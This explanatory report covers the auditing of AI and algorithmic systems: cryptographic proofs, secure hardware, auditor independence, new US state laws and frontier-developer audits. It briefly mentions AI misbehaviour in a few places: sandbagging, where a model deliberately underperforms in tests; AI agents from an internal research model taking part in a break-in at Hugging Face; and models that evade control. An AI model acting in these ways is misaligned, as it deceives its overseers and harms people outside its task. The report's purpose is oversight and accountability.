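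General-purpose tools are much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 104 seconds for 16 tokens on ordinary processors. In one test in *NanoZK* (2026), the toolkit that South and colleagues used ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine. *NanoZK* avoids this by proving the model in small pieces.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that requires less computation. It commits to all the values in a run, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds. But the method reveals some of the model's weights, and a spot check is weaker evidence than a proof of the whole calculation.

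### Proofs of fairness

A bank could also prove something about how it treats people. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, designed a certificate for each customer. It starts from the idea that a model should give similar people the same result, whatever their sex or nationality. For an applicant *x*\*, the certificate is a distance ε such that every person *x* whose other characteristics lie within ε of hers gets the same decision:

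‖*x* − *x*\*‖ ≤ ε implies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*\*)

Here *f* is the model, and the distance ignores sensitive characteristics such as sex. For each possible value of these characteristics, the software searches for the nearest point where the decision would change, then reports the smallest distance. To limit the computation needed for the proof, it uses an estimate that can understate the true distance but never overstate it. If ε is above zero, changing only the applicant's sex would not have changed the result.

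On the German credit data, the certificate and proof took an average of 1.17 minutes on one processor, and the proof was 43.5 kilobytes. But the networks had at most ten hidden neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may not be practical for very large models. *FairZK* (2025) handled a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It calculates a limit on unfairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a particular set of people.

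FairProof's certificate would not settle every discrimination complaint. Like a test that changes only the name on a CV, it can miss a rule on career gaps that disadvantages women. The law also sets no minimum ε that a certificate must meet.

Other proofs cover the training of a model. In ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, a company commits to its data and model, proves that it trained the model on that data, and then answers auditors' questions with further proofs. Checking whether a small film recommender had pushed an item down its ranking cost about $10, and searching 1,020 training images for copyrighted material cost $108. Auditing how the recommendations would change if the company altered its inputs or settings cost $8,456, because it required proving the training twice. Each proof took about 10 milliseconds to check.

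A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), also describes a system for proving that a company trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. Proofs of training are still limited for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a challenge of 512 tokens takes 16 to 131 seconds for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so at that speed an auditor could check only a small sample.

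### A valid proof of a misleading test

A company can pass a cryptographic audit with a bad model if it knows the test in advance. Luck and colleagues built training data so that a model trained honestly on them would do well on the auditor's test and badly elsewhere. One model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data of the same kind. The proofs were valid, and the company used the same model throughout. Six of the nine published schemes that the researchers reviewed were at least partly open to such attacks.

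To prevent this, the company should commit to its model before it sees the test, and the auditor should draw new data independent of the model and its training. The auditor loses this protection by reusing a test set after the company has learned much of it. FairProof does not rely on a shared test set because it calculates a certificate for each real applicant, though the certificate addresses a narrower question.

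### Secure hardware

Secure hardware is a faster way to link a decision to an audited model, but people have to trust the company that makes or runs it. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside.

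Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and produces an attestation and an encryption key.
2. The model's owner and the auditor check the attestation, then send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. A public log stores the statement.
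4. When a customer later sends a question, an enclave loads the model and stops if its fingerprint does not match the log.
5. The customer receives the answer with an attestation that links it to the question, the model and the audit result.

The prototype ran a language model with 8 billion parameters, far larger than most models in the previous year's zero-knowledge experiments. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

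The model fit into the enclave only after it was compressed. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The design allows a company to audit the compressed version and offer customers the full one, on the grounds that the first is a valid approximation of the second. That justification would be weak for a loan decision, because the two versions could disagree about the same applicant, so the bank should use the version the auditor tested.

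Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, for example by observing traces that a computation leaves outside the protected memory. Running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also give an attacker more places to steal the model from. A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on a hardware manufacturer, so it is the better choice for small scoring models, where it takes little computation.

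### What the applicant would learn

Suppose the bank sends the refused applicant a valid zero-knowledge proof, and the auditor has certified the commitment it refers to. The proof answers her original question, but she may have others:

| Her question | Does the proof answer it? | Where else she could look |
|---|---|---|
| Did the audited model produce this output? | Yes | |
| Did it use the input that the bank disclosed to her? | Yes, if the proof covers that input | |
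| Was the information about her true? | No | Her own records and the credit bureau's |
| Did the bank follow the model's output? | Only if the proof also covers the final rule | The bank's record of the decision |
| Was the criterion lawful? | No | A regulator or a court |
| Were the training data sound? | No, though a proof of training can show which data the bank used | An examination of the data |

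If the credit bureau had confused her with someone who had missed payments, the model could have processed the false record correctly and the proof would still be valid. She would have to find the mistake by asking to see her data, which the GDPR lets her do. The proof would then help her by establishing that the model had used the false record. An expert could correct the record, run the model again and find out whether she would have got the loan without the mistake.

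Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not make a policy good. A bank that always refused people from one district could prove it had followed its rule every time. The same proof could help a court, since the bank could no longer claim a refusal was an isolated error.

For many banks, a commitment and a good log would be a sensible and inexpensive first step. An authority that received a complaint could have an expert open the commitment and replay the decision in confidence. But someone has to pursue each case, and that can take years. CK was still trying to enforce her 2019 judgment when the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2025. If the bank sent a proof with every refusal, applicants could avoid that wait, but only on the narrow question of which model the bank used. The bank would have to plan for these proofs when it built the system, because neither a proof nor a replay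 can recover an input that nobody kept.

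## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A cryptographic proof can show a refused loan applicant that the bank used the audited model, but it gives her no reason to trust the auditor. Whether she should trust the auditor depends partly on its independence: who appoints and pays it, whether it has a right to see the system, whether it may publish its findings, and who checks its work. An auditor can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, a university team that takes no money from the bank may never see the model. An accountancy firm that the bank hires may see all of it but need permission to publish.

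### Internal, hired, official and uninvited auditors

The usual labels are confusing. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, follow the convention that an outside firm engaged to do an audit is a "third party", whereas *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes such contractors, including the four big accountancy firms, as a "second party". It is clearer to name auditors by how they come to do the job:

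| Auditor | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who controls publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The company, as employer | Usually wide | The company | A developer's own team testing a product before release |
| Hired | The company, as client | What the contract or a law provides | The company, unless a law requires publication | EY's audit of YouTube |
| Officially appointed | A public body | A legal right | The public body or the law | The New York State Comptroller's audit of how the city enforced its hiring law |
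| Uninvited | The auditor or its funder | What an outsider can obtain | The auditor | The tests of TikTok with paired accounts |

Raji and colleagues give examples of problems with most of these. Google dismissed internal researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. The hiring-software vendor HireVue controlled the scope of an audit it had commissioned, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising without its consent.

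Uninvited auditors have still found problems that official ones missed. The US government's standards institute regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for everyone. It began measuring this only after Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 test, and found that some programs misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

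In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audit AI or do closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. They concluded that without common standards, outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim that its system has been audited. They recommended involving the people a system is most likely to harm, and formally evaluating auditors, perhaps with accreditation.

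Raji and colleagues compared 13 American audit systems in other industries, from toys to nursing homes. In six, the company chooses and pays an outside auditor, who must hold an official accreditation. Only two of those six have any rule on rotating auditors. All 13 give the auditor some access to confidential information, which auditors of algorithms often lack. Raji and colleagues warn that if the company also sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and the result has few consequences, an outside audit may work no differently from an internal one.

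An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Studies that Raji and colleagues cite found that car owners were less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had failed their car, and that stations with more opportunity to sell other services passed more cars that should have failed. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. The evidence for requiring companies to change auditors regularly is mixed, because an auditor who stays longer also learns more about the company. Most of these studies used data from existing markets, where it is hard to separate the effect of payment from differences between the companies and their auditors.

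### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment there that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year and sends pollution readings to the state regulator. The rules required auditors to recertify every two years, limited a firm to auditing the same plant for three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify anyone who filed a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not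 taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around two cities and randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
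4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The repeat visits made cheating risky. If the engineers picked readings independently, an auditor who invented ten had an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where plants would look compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than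 in the repeat visits.

The new system reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting remained, since readings still clustered below the particulate limit more than they should have.

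About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator was already willing to act and had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. Better audits might have changed little if plants had not expected penalties.

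### What the experiment can tell auditors of algorithms

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Raji and colleagues cite it as evidence that auditors are more accurate when the auditee does not pay them, which is a more specific conclusion than the experiment supports. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system. The parts probably also depend on each other. A central fund would do little if companies could still pick the most lenient auditor, and an assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the work.

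The researchers also raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves. A government that ran such a scheme permanently might face pressure to favour certain firms, and the experiment did not test that.

Pollution is easier to check than most of what algorithm auditors examine. The law sets a numerical limit for each pollutant, and two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. New York's bias audits come closest to this, because auditors calculate the result from records. The city could pick one audit in five, obtain the original records and repeat the calculation. It would also have to check that the employer had supplied the right records, since an auditor can do the calculation correctly on a misleading sample.

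A repeat visit would be much less useful for checking an audit of an online platform's duty to reduce systemic risks. The law sets no threshold, so two honest auditors could disagree, and paying them to agree might only encourage conventional answers. Random assignment of auditors would still have helped, because it would have prevented X from replacing the auditor that had given it a failing assessment on these duties.

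The experiment therefore supports reform most strongly where the criterion is fixed and someone can repeat the test. It also gives a reason to doubt that certification is enough by itself, because Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they were certified, rotated and liable to lose their licences.

### State auditors and statutory access

State audit offices do not need consent from the bodies they audit. The Netherlands Court of Audit chooses its own subjects and has a legal right to information from ministries. The state pays for its work, and its members hold office until they reach retirement age, so a ministry cannot replace an auditor who criticises it.

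In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the court applied criteria from a framework it had published the year before. The criteria covered governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls (such as who can log in and change the software), and ethics. Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police did not check for bias in their Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when incidents are likely. The agency responsible for identity data could not itself verify that its software judged the quality of passport photographs correctly.

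The agencies had not chosen the auditor, which used published criteria and had access to systems in use. But many of the criteria concern controls rather than individual decisions, and the nine algorithms audited are too few to represent the whole government.

The court reports to parliament and cannot order an agency to stop using an algorithm. In 2024 it followed up with a wider survey, *Focus on AI in Central Government*, and found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they used. The survey covered different systems, so it does not show whether the agencies had corrected the faults found in 2022, but it suggests that the earlier audit had not led the rest of government to examine its own systems.

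The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's hiring law had a similar limit, because the city would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors found. A legal right to information can make an audit much better informed without giving the auditor any power over what happens next.

### New laws in California and Virginia

Most companies will keep hiring their own auditors, and American states have begun to regulate who can do the work. On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, as StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Neither law requires a company to have an audit, although Illinois now requires one for the largest AI developers.

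The first law, SB 813, lets auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks apply to be designated "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free of control by the companies they audit. A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each organisation must report annually on its methods and changes to its funding. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit done to the recognised standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

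From January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who offers or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Auditors must describe their procedures and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They cannot evaluate their own work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit while employed by the auditee in the previous 12 months. They also cannot negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit. The final version dropped an earlier draft's ban on taking such a job for a year afterwards.

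An audit report under AB 1405 must state its limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's access. These details would help an outside reader, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the auditee. The agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct. A company that received a lenient report has little reason to complain, and the people affected may never see the report. The law protects the auditor's employees if they report violations, and they may be the most likely to complain. New York City's hiring law also relied on complaints, and this worked badly.

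Virginia's HB 797, *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), orders a study of whether the state should set up a framework for verification organisations and, if so, whether it could license them. The state has not licensed any. The commission had until 1 November 2026 to report, and the legislature set aside $25,000 for the work in a budget amendment, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for third-party audits and testified at hearings on the California bills, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

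### Comparison with company auditors

Supporters of these laws often compare AI auditors with the firms that check company accounts. The United States regulates those firms more closely than California will regulate AI auditors. The energy company Enron paid the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. After Enron's overstated profits came to light, Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

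| | Oversight board for company auditors | California's SB 813 | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must auditors join? | Yes, to audit listed companies | No | Yes, from 2029, for covered audits |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The company | The company may | The company may |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | The board inspects audit firms regularly | Auditors report annually on their methods | The agency may investigate after a complaint |
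| What can the auditor lose? | Money, through fines, and the right to audit | Its designation | Its registration, with possible referral to the Attorney General |

The California laws most clearly lack inspections like the board's. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, who typically audited foreign companies. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the effect of repeat visits in Gujarat. California could move closer to this model, since AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further regulations and requires auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years, which would give inspectors records to examine.

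Even with the oversight board, companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. Raji and colleagues recommend a similar board for AI, but they also want a regulator or accreditation body to choose auditors, or a central fund to pay them. A board can punish bad audits after it finds them, and central appointment would also give auditors less reason to produce them.

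### Cost, capture and scarce expertise

Industry groups object that these schemes add cost without proven benefits. The trade association Chamber of Progress told a Virginia committee that the first version of HB 797 would add complexity "without clear evidence of improved consumer protection or public safety" (Virginia House of Delegates, *Public Comments for 01/28/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation*, 2026). This is a fair description of the evidence on AI, since nobody has tested algorithm audits with an experiment like the one in Gujarat. The auditors in Gujarat were also paid nearly twice the usual fee. But much of the extra money paid for measurements that the cheaper auditors had apparently not been making, so the usual fee was a poor guide to the cost of a real audit.

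A larger risk is that the industry ends up controlling its auditors by shaping the rules. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional audit firms, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital, in which these organisations turn legal duties into projects of their own. California's working groups under SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The agency needs the engineers' knowledge, but they will help write criteria for the people who audit their employers. AB 1405 also favours licensed accountants. It treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and their own licensing board investigates complaints against them.

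Competent auditors are also scarce. Three firms did nearly all the first audits of large online platforms in the EU, so random assignment could easily give a platform an auditor that already sells it other services. Regulators are short of competent staff too. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new positions because the agency lacked the capacity to do this work.

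The California Chamber of Commerce called a draft of AB 1405 premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to the meeting-summary site Citizen Portal. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports part of this objection, noting that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A registry could make unreliable methods look official, even though the state must publish a disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors are unlikely to invest in better methods until someone needs them. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If so, demand for audits will arrive before California's registration rules apply.

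### When one AI audits another

Expert auditors are scarce, but they can check more by having AI do some of the work. An AI agent could read every decision a hiring tool made in a year, while a person could read only a sample. But if the agent and the hiring tool are built on the same model, the agent may overlook the hiring tool's mistakes. This problem could remain even if a regulator appointed and paid the auditor.

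*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* calculates the effect. Let *p*ₐ be the chance that the audited system misses a fault, *p*ᵦ the chance that the auditor misses it, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is:

*p*ₐ*p*ᵦ + ρ√[*p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ)*p*ᵦ(1 − *p*ᵦ)]

Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults, so the auditor catches 90% of the faults that the first system missed. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 4.5 percentage points, so both miss 5.5% of faults and the auditor catches only 45% of those that the first system missed.

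Adding auditors of the same kind helps less than adding independent ones, because their opinions are correlated. If each pair of *n* auditors has correlation ρ, their combined opinions are worth about as much as those of *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above two. The paper cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families together provided the equivalent of roughly two independent votes.

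This happens because some faults can't be detected by any copy. The 5.5% in the example could arise if neither system could detect 5.3% of all faults, and each independently missed 5% of the rest. Extra copies would eventually catch nearly all the faults missed by chance, but none of the 5.3%.

The paper grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, which technical components it shares with the auditee, and how well its evidence resists tampering. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a publicly appointed auditor with excellent records gets a poor grade if its AI tool runs on the auditee's model. That seems right for checks that only the AI performs. If a person repeats the important checks, the paper treats those as free of shared components.

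Using a different company's model should help, but it does not guarantee independent errors. In an older experiment the paper cites, Knight and Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of the same software, and the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Some inputs are hard for everyone, including human reviewers. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and an auditor would have to measure the real figure, for example by planting known faults and counting how many both systems miss.

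California's rules do not deal directly with audit firms that rent the same model as their clients. AB 1405 stops auditors from evaluating their own work, but the ban would probably not apply to these firms because they did not build the model. SB 813 requires applicants to list the technologies they propose to use, which gives the agency a chance to ask which models those technologies depend on.

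## Audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face audits too. An audit of a hiring tool covers one piece of software and its effects on applicants, while an audit of a frontier developer mostly covers the company's claims about safety and security. The company may claim, for example, that its newest model cannot help a novice make a weapon, or that nobody can copy the model's weights. Such an audit may involve no applicants or decisions, and therefore no selection rate to calculate.

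### Why auditors look at the whole company

A frontier developer can cause harm with a model it has never released. OpenAI attributes much of its agents' activity in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to a research model it used only internally. An auditor who examined only the products OpenAI sells would have missed that model.

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, a developer has many models at once, including previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the auditor may see only the safest one. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when someone gives it tools and lets it run for hours. Safeguards on the public service also don't stop a thief who copies the weights and runs the model without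 them.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and governance together. Governance includes who decides on a release, what incentives those people have and whether staff cut corners. Hardware matters because training a large model requires it. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 3 million chip-days, and its records account for only 2.7 million. The other 300,000 chip-days would be enough to run 10,000 chips all month on work unknown to the auditor.

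This is a convincing argument for auditing a wider subject, but a wider subject makes it harder to find a fixed criterion. Two auditors can agree on whether an impact ratio is above 0.8 and still disagree about whether a company has a good safety culture. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare the company with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. So far, American laws on frontier models mostly use the company's own policies as the criterion.

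### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit gives its readers. The levels do not measure safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The proposal's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust |
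|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, by querying several versions with some safeguards on and off; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems, with grey-box access; samples of training logs, incident records, decision records and wider interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
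| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, process or decision, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this and the hardware itself, with short-notice inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has an evasion technique or a way to break the cryptography that experts don't know about |

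After an AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This resembles what accountants call limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions would not call it an audit. The auditor could easily miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and could not find a second model that the company had not mentioned. Still, AAL-1 was the best level of audit that existed when they wrote.

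At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers use, and looks for sandbagging, where a model does worse in a test than it could. They also read decision records to see whether staff followed the company's release rules. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company that planned its deception could still mislead the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in shared methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

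The upper levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible, partly because the tools don't exist. An AAL-3 auditor would need an account of the company's computing power good enough to reveal a large undisclosed training run. Cryptographic records such as proofs of training would have to support that account, but these proofs are still far too slow for a large language model. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that a well-funded company will cheat whenever it can, so the chips would have to produce proof of what they ran, and auditors would take some apart to look for tampering.

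The institutions that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require don't exist either. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, and an oversight body would read the unredacted reports and inspect the audit. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, because Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they marked both dates as uncertain.

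Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in demand for audits. The scale is still useful because it requires auditors to state what they accepted without checking. Otherwise, a reader could mistake three weeks of queries for an examination of the company.

### The state laws

Three American states now regulate frontier AI developers. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares their laws.

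| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

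All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", which is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. In California and New York, the framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess these risks, but neither state requires an audit.

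Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, after it passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has "substantially complied" with the Act.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and forbid notes or copies.

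In the report, the auditor has to:

- describe whether the developer substantially complied
- describe and explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements
- assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- set out the methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, so even the officials who enforce the law first see a version that the developer has edited. The developer keeps the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

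### The European code of practice

The European Union relies more on outside tests of models than on audits of companies. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. They may skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. Such evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often.

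Brundage and colleagues note that the risks they want auditors to cover largely match those in the code and the state laws. But an outside test of one model, which they call an evaluation, would reveal little to the public about a second model that the company used only internally, unless the company also gave that model to the evaluators.

### What "substantially complied" can mean

The criterion for an Illinois audit is fixed in advance, but the developer writes much of it. The Act requires a large developer to follow its own framework, including the thresholds it has chosen for catastrophic risk. One company might promise to hold back any model that could guide a beginner through a cyberattack, while another might hold back only a model that could carry out the attack alone, and both could comply fully. The developer can also change its framework during the year, provided it publishes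 and justifies any material change within 30 days, so the auditor has to establish which version applied when.

The word "substantially" adds to the uncertainty because auditors can interpret it differently. Suppose a company's framework promises certain tests before every release, but the company skips them for the most capable of the 12 models it releases in a year. One auditor might find substantial compliance because the company tested the other 11, while another might decide that the omission matters more. The duty to describe each material deviation is therefore more useful than the verdict, because readers can judge the omission for themselves unless the developer has redacted the description.

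SB 315 gives the auditor a right to materials, but Latham & Watkins mention no right to run a model. An auditor might therefore have to rely on the developer's own test results, as auditors of online platforms often relied on the platforms' risk assessments. The Act is stronger on scope. According to LegiScan, a developer's framework must address the risks of models the developer uses internally, so an auditor who checks compliance has to look beyond the public products. The Act doesn't appear to set a level of assurance for the auditor's conclusion, so readers have to work out from the description of methods how much the auditor took on trust.

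That description would help a second auditor repeat the work. But if the developer didn't let the first auditor copy anything, the developer must still have the same materials and provide them again for the second to do so.

The independence rule prevents the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as a bonus for a clean report, but the developer still chooses whom to hire each year. Latham & Watkins expect few auditors to qualify at first, since accountants may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Having few auditors to choose from makes it harder for a developer to find a lenient one. But few developers exceed the revenue threshold, so an auditor who loses one client may have trouble replacing it.

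The result reaches the Attorney General, who can sue. The highest penalty, $3 million, is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.006% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Publishing an unfavourable report may well deter the largest companies more than the penalty does.

### The White House accord

The Illinois agency can accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules. Congress has not passed such a law. A June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a part on independent verification. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress is at an impasse and President Trump opposes legislation.

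The administration has instead obtained promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, to give the staff who oversee this work enough power, to accept outside assessment, and to have an independent committee of the board review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

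The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce how it plans to introduce technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies will put minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

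These dates are in an odd order, because the auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they might be expected to apply, and the board committees may meet before any auditor has reported. The December commitments also do not specify how much access auditors must get or require companies to publish the results. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December for a few weeks of black-box tests, and it could keep the results private.

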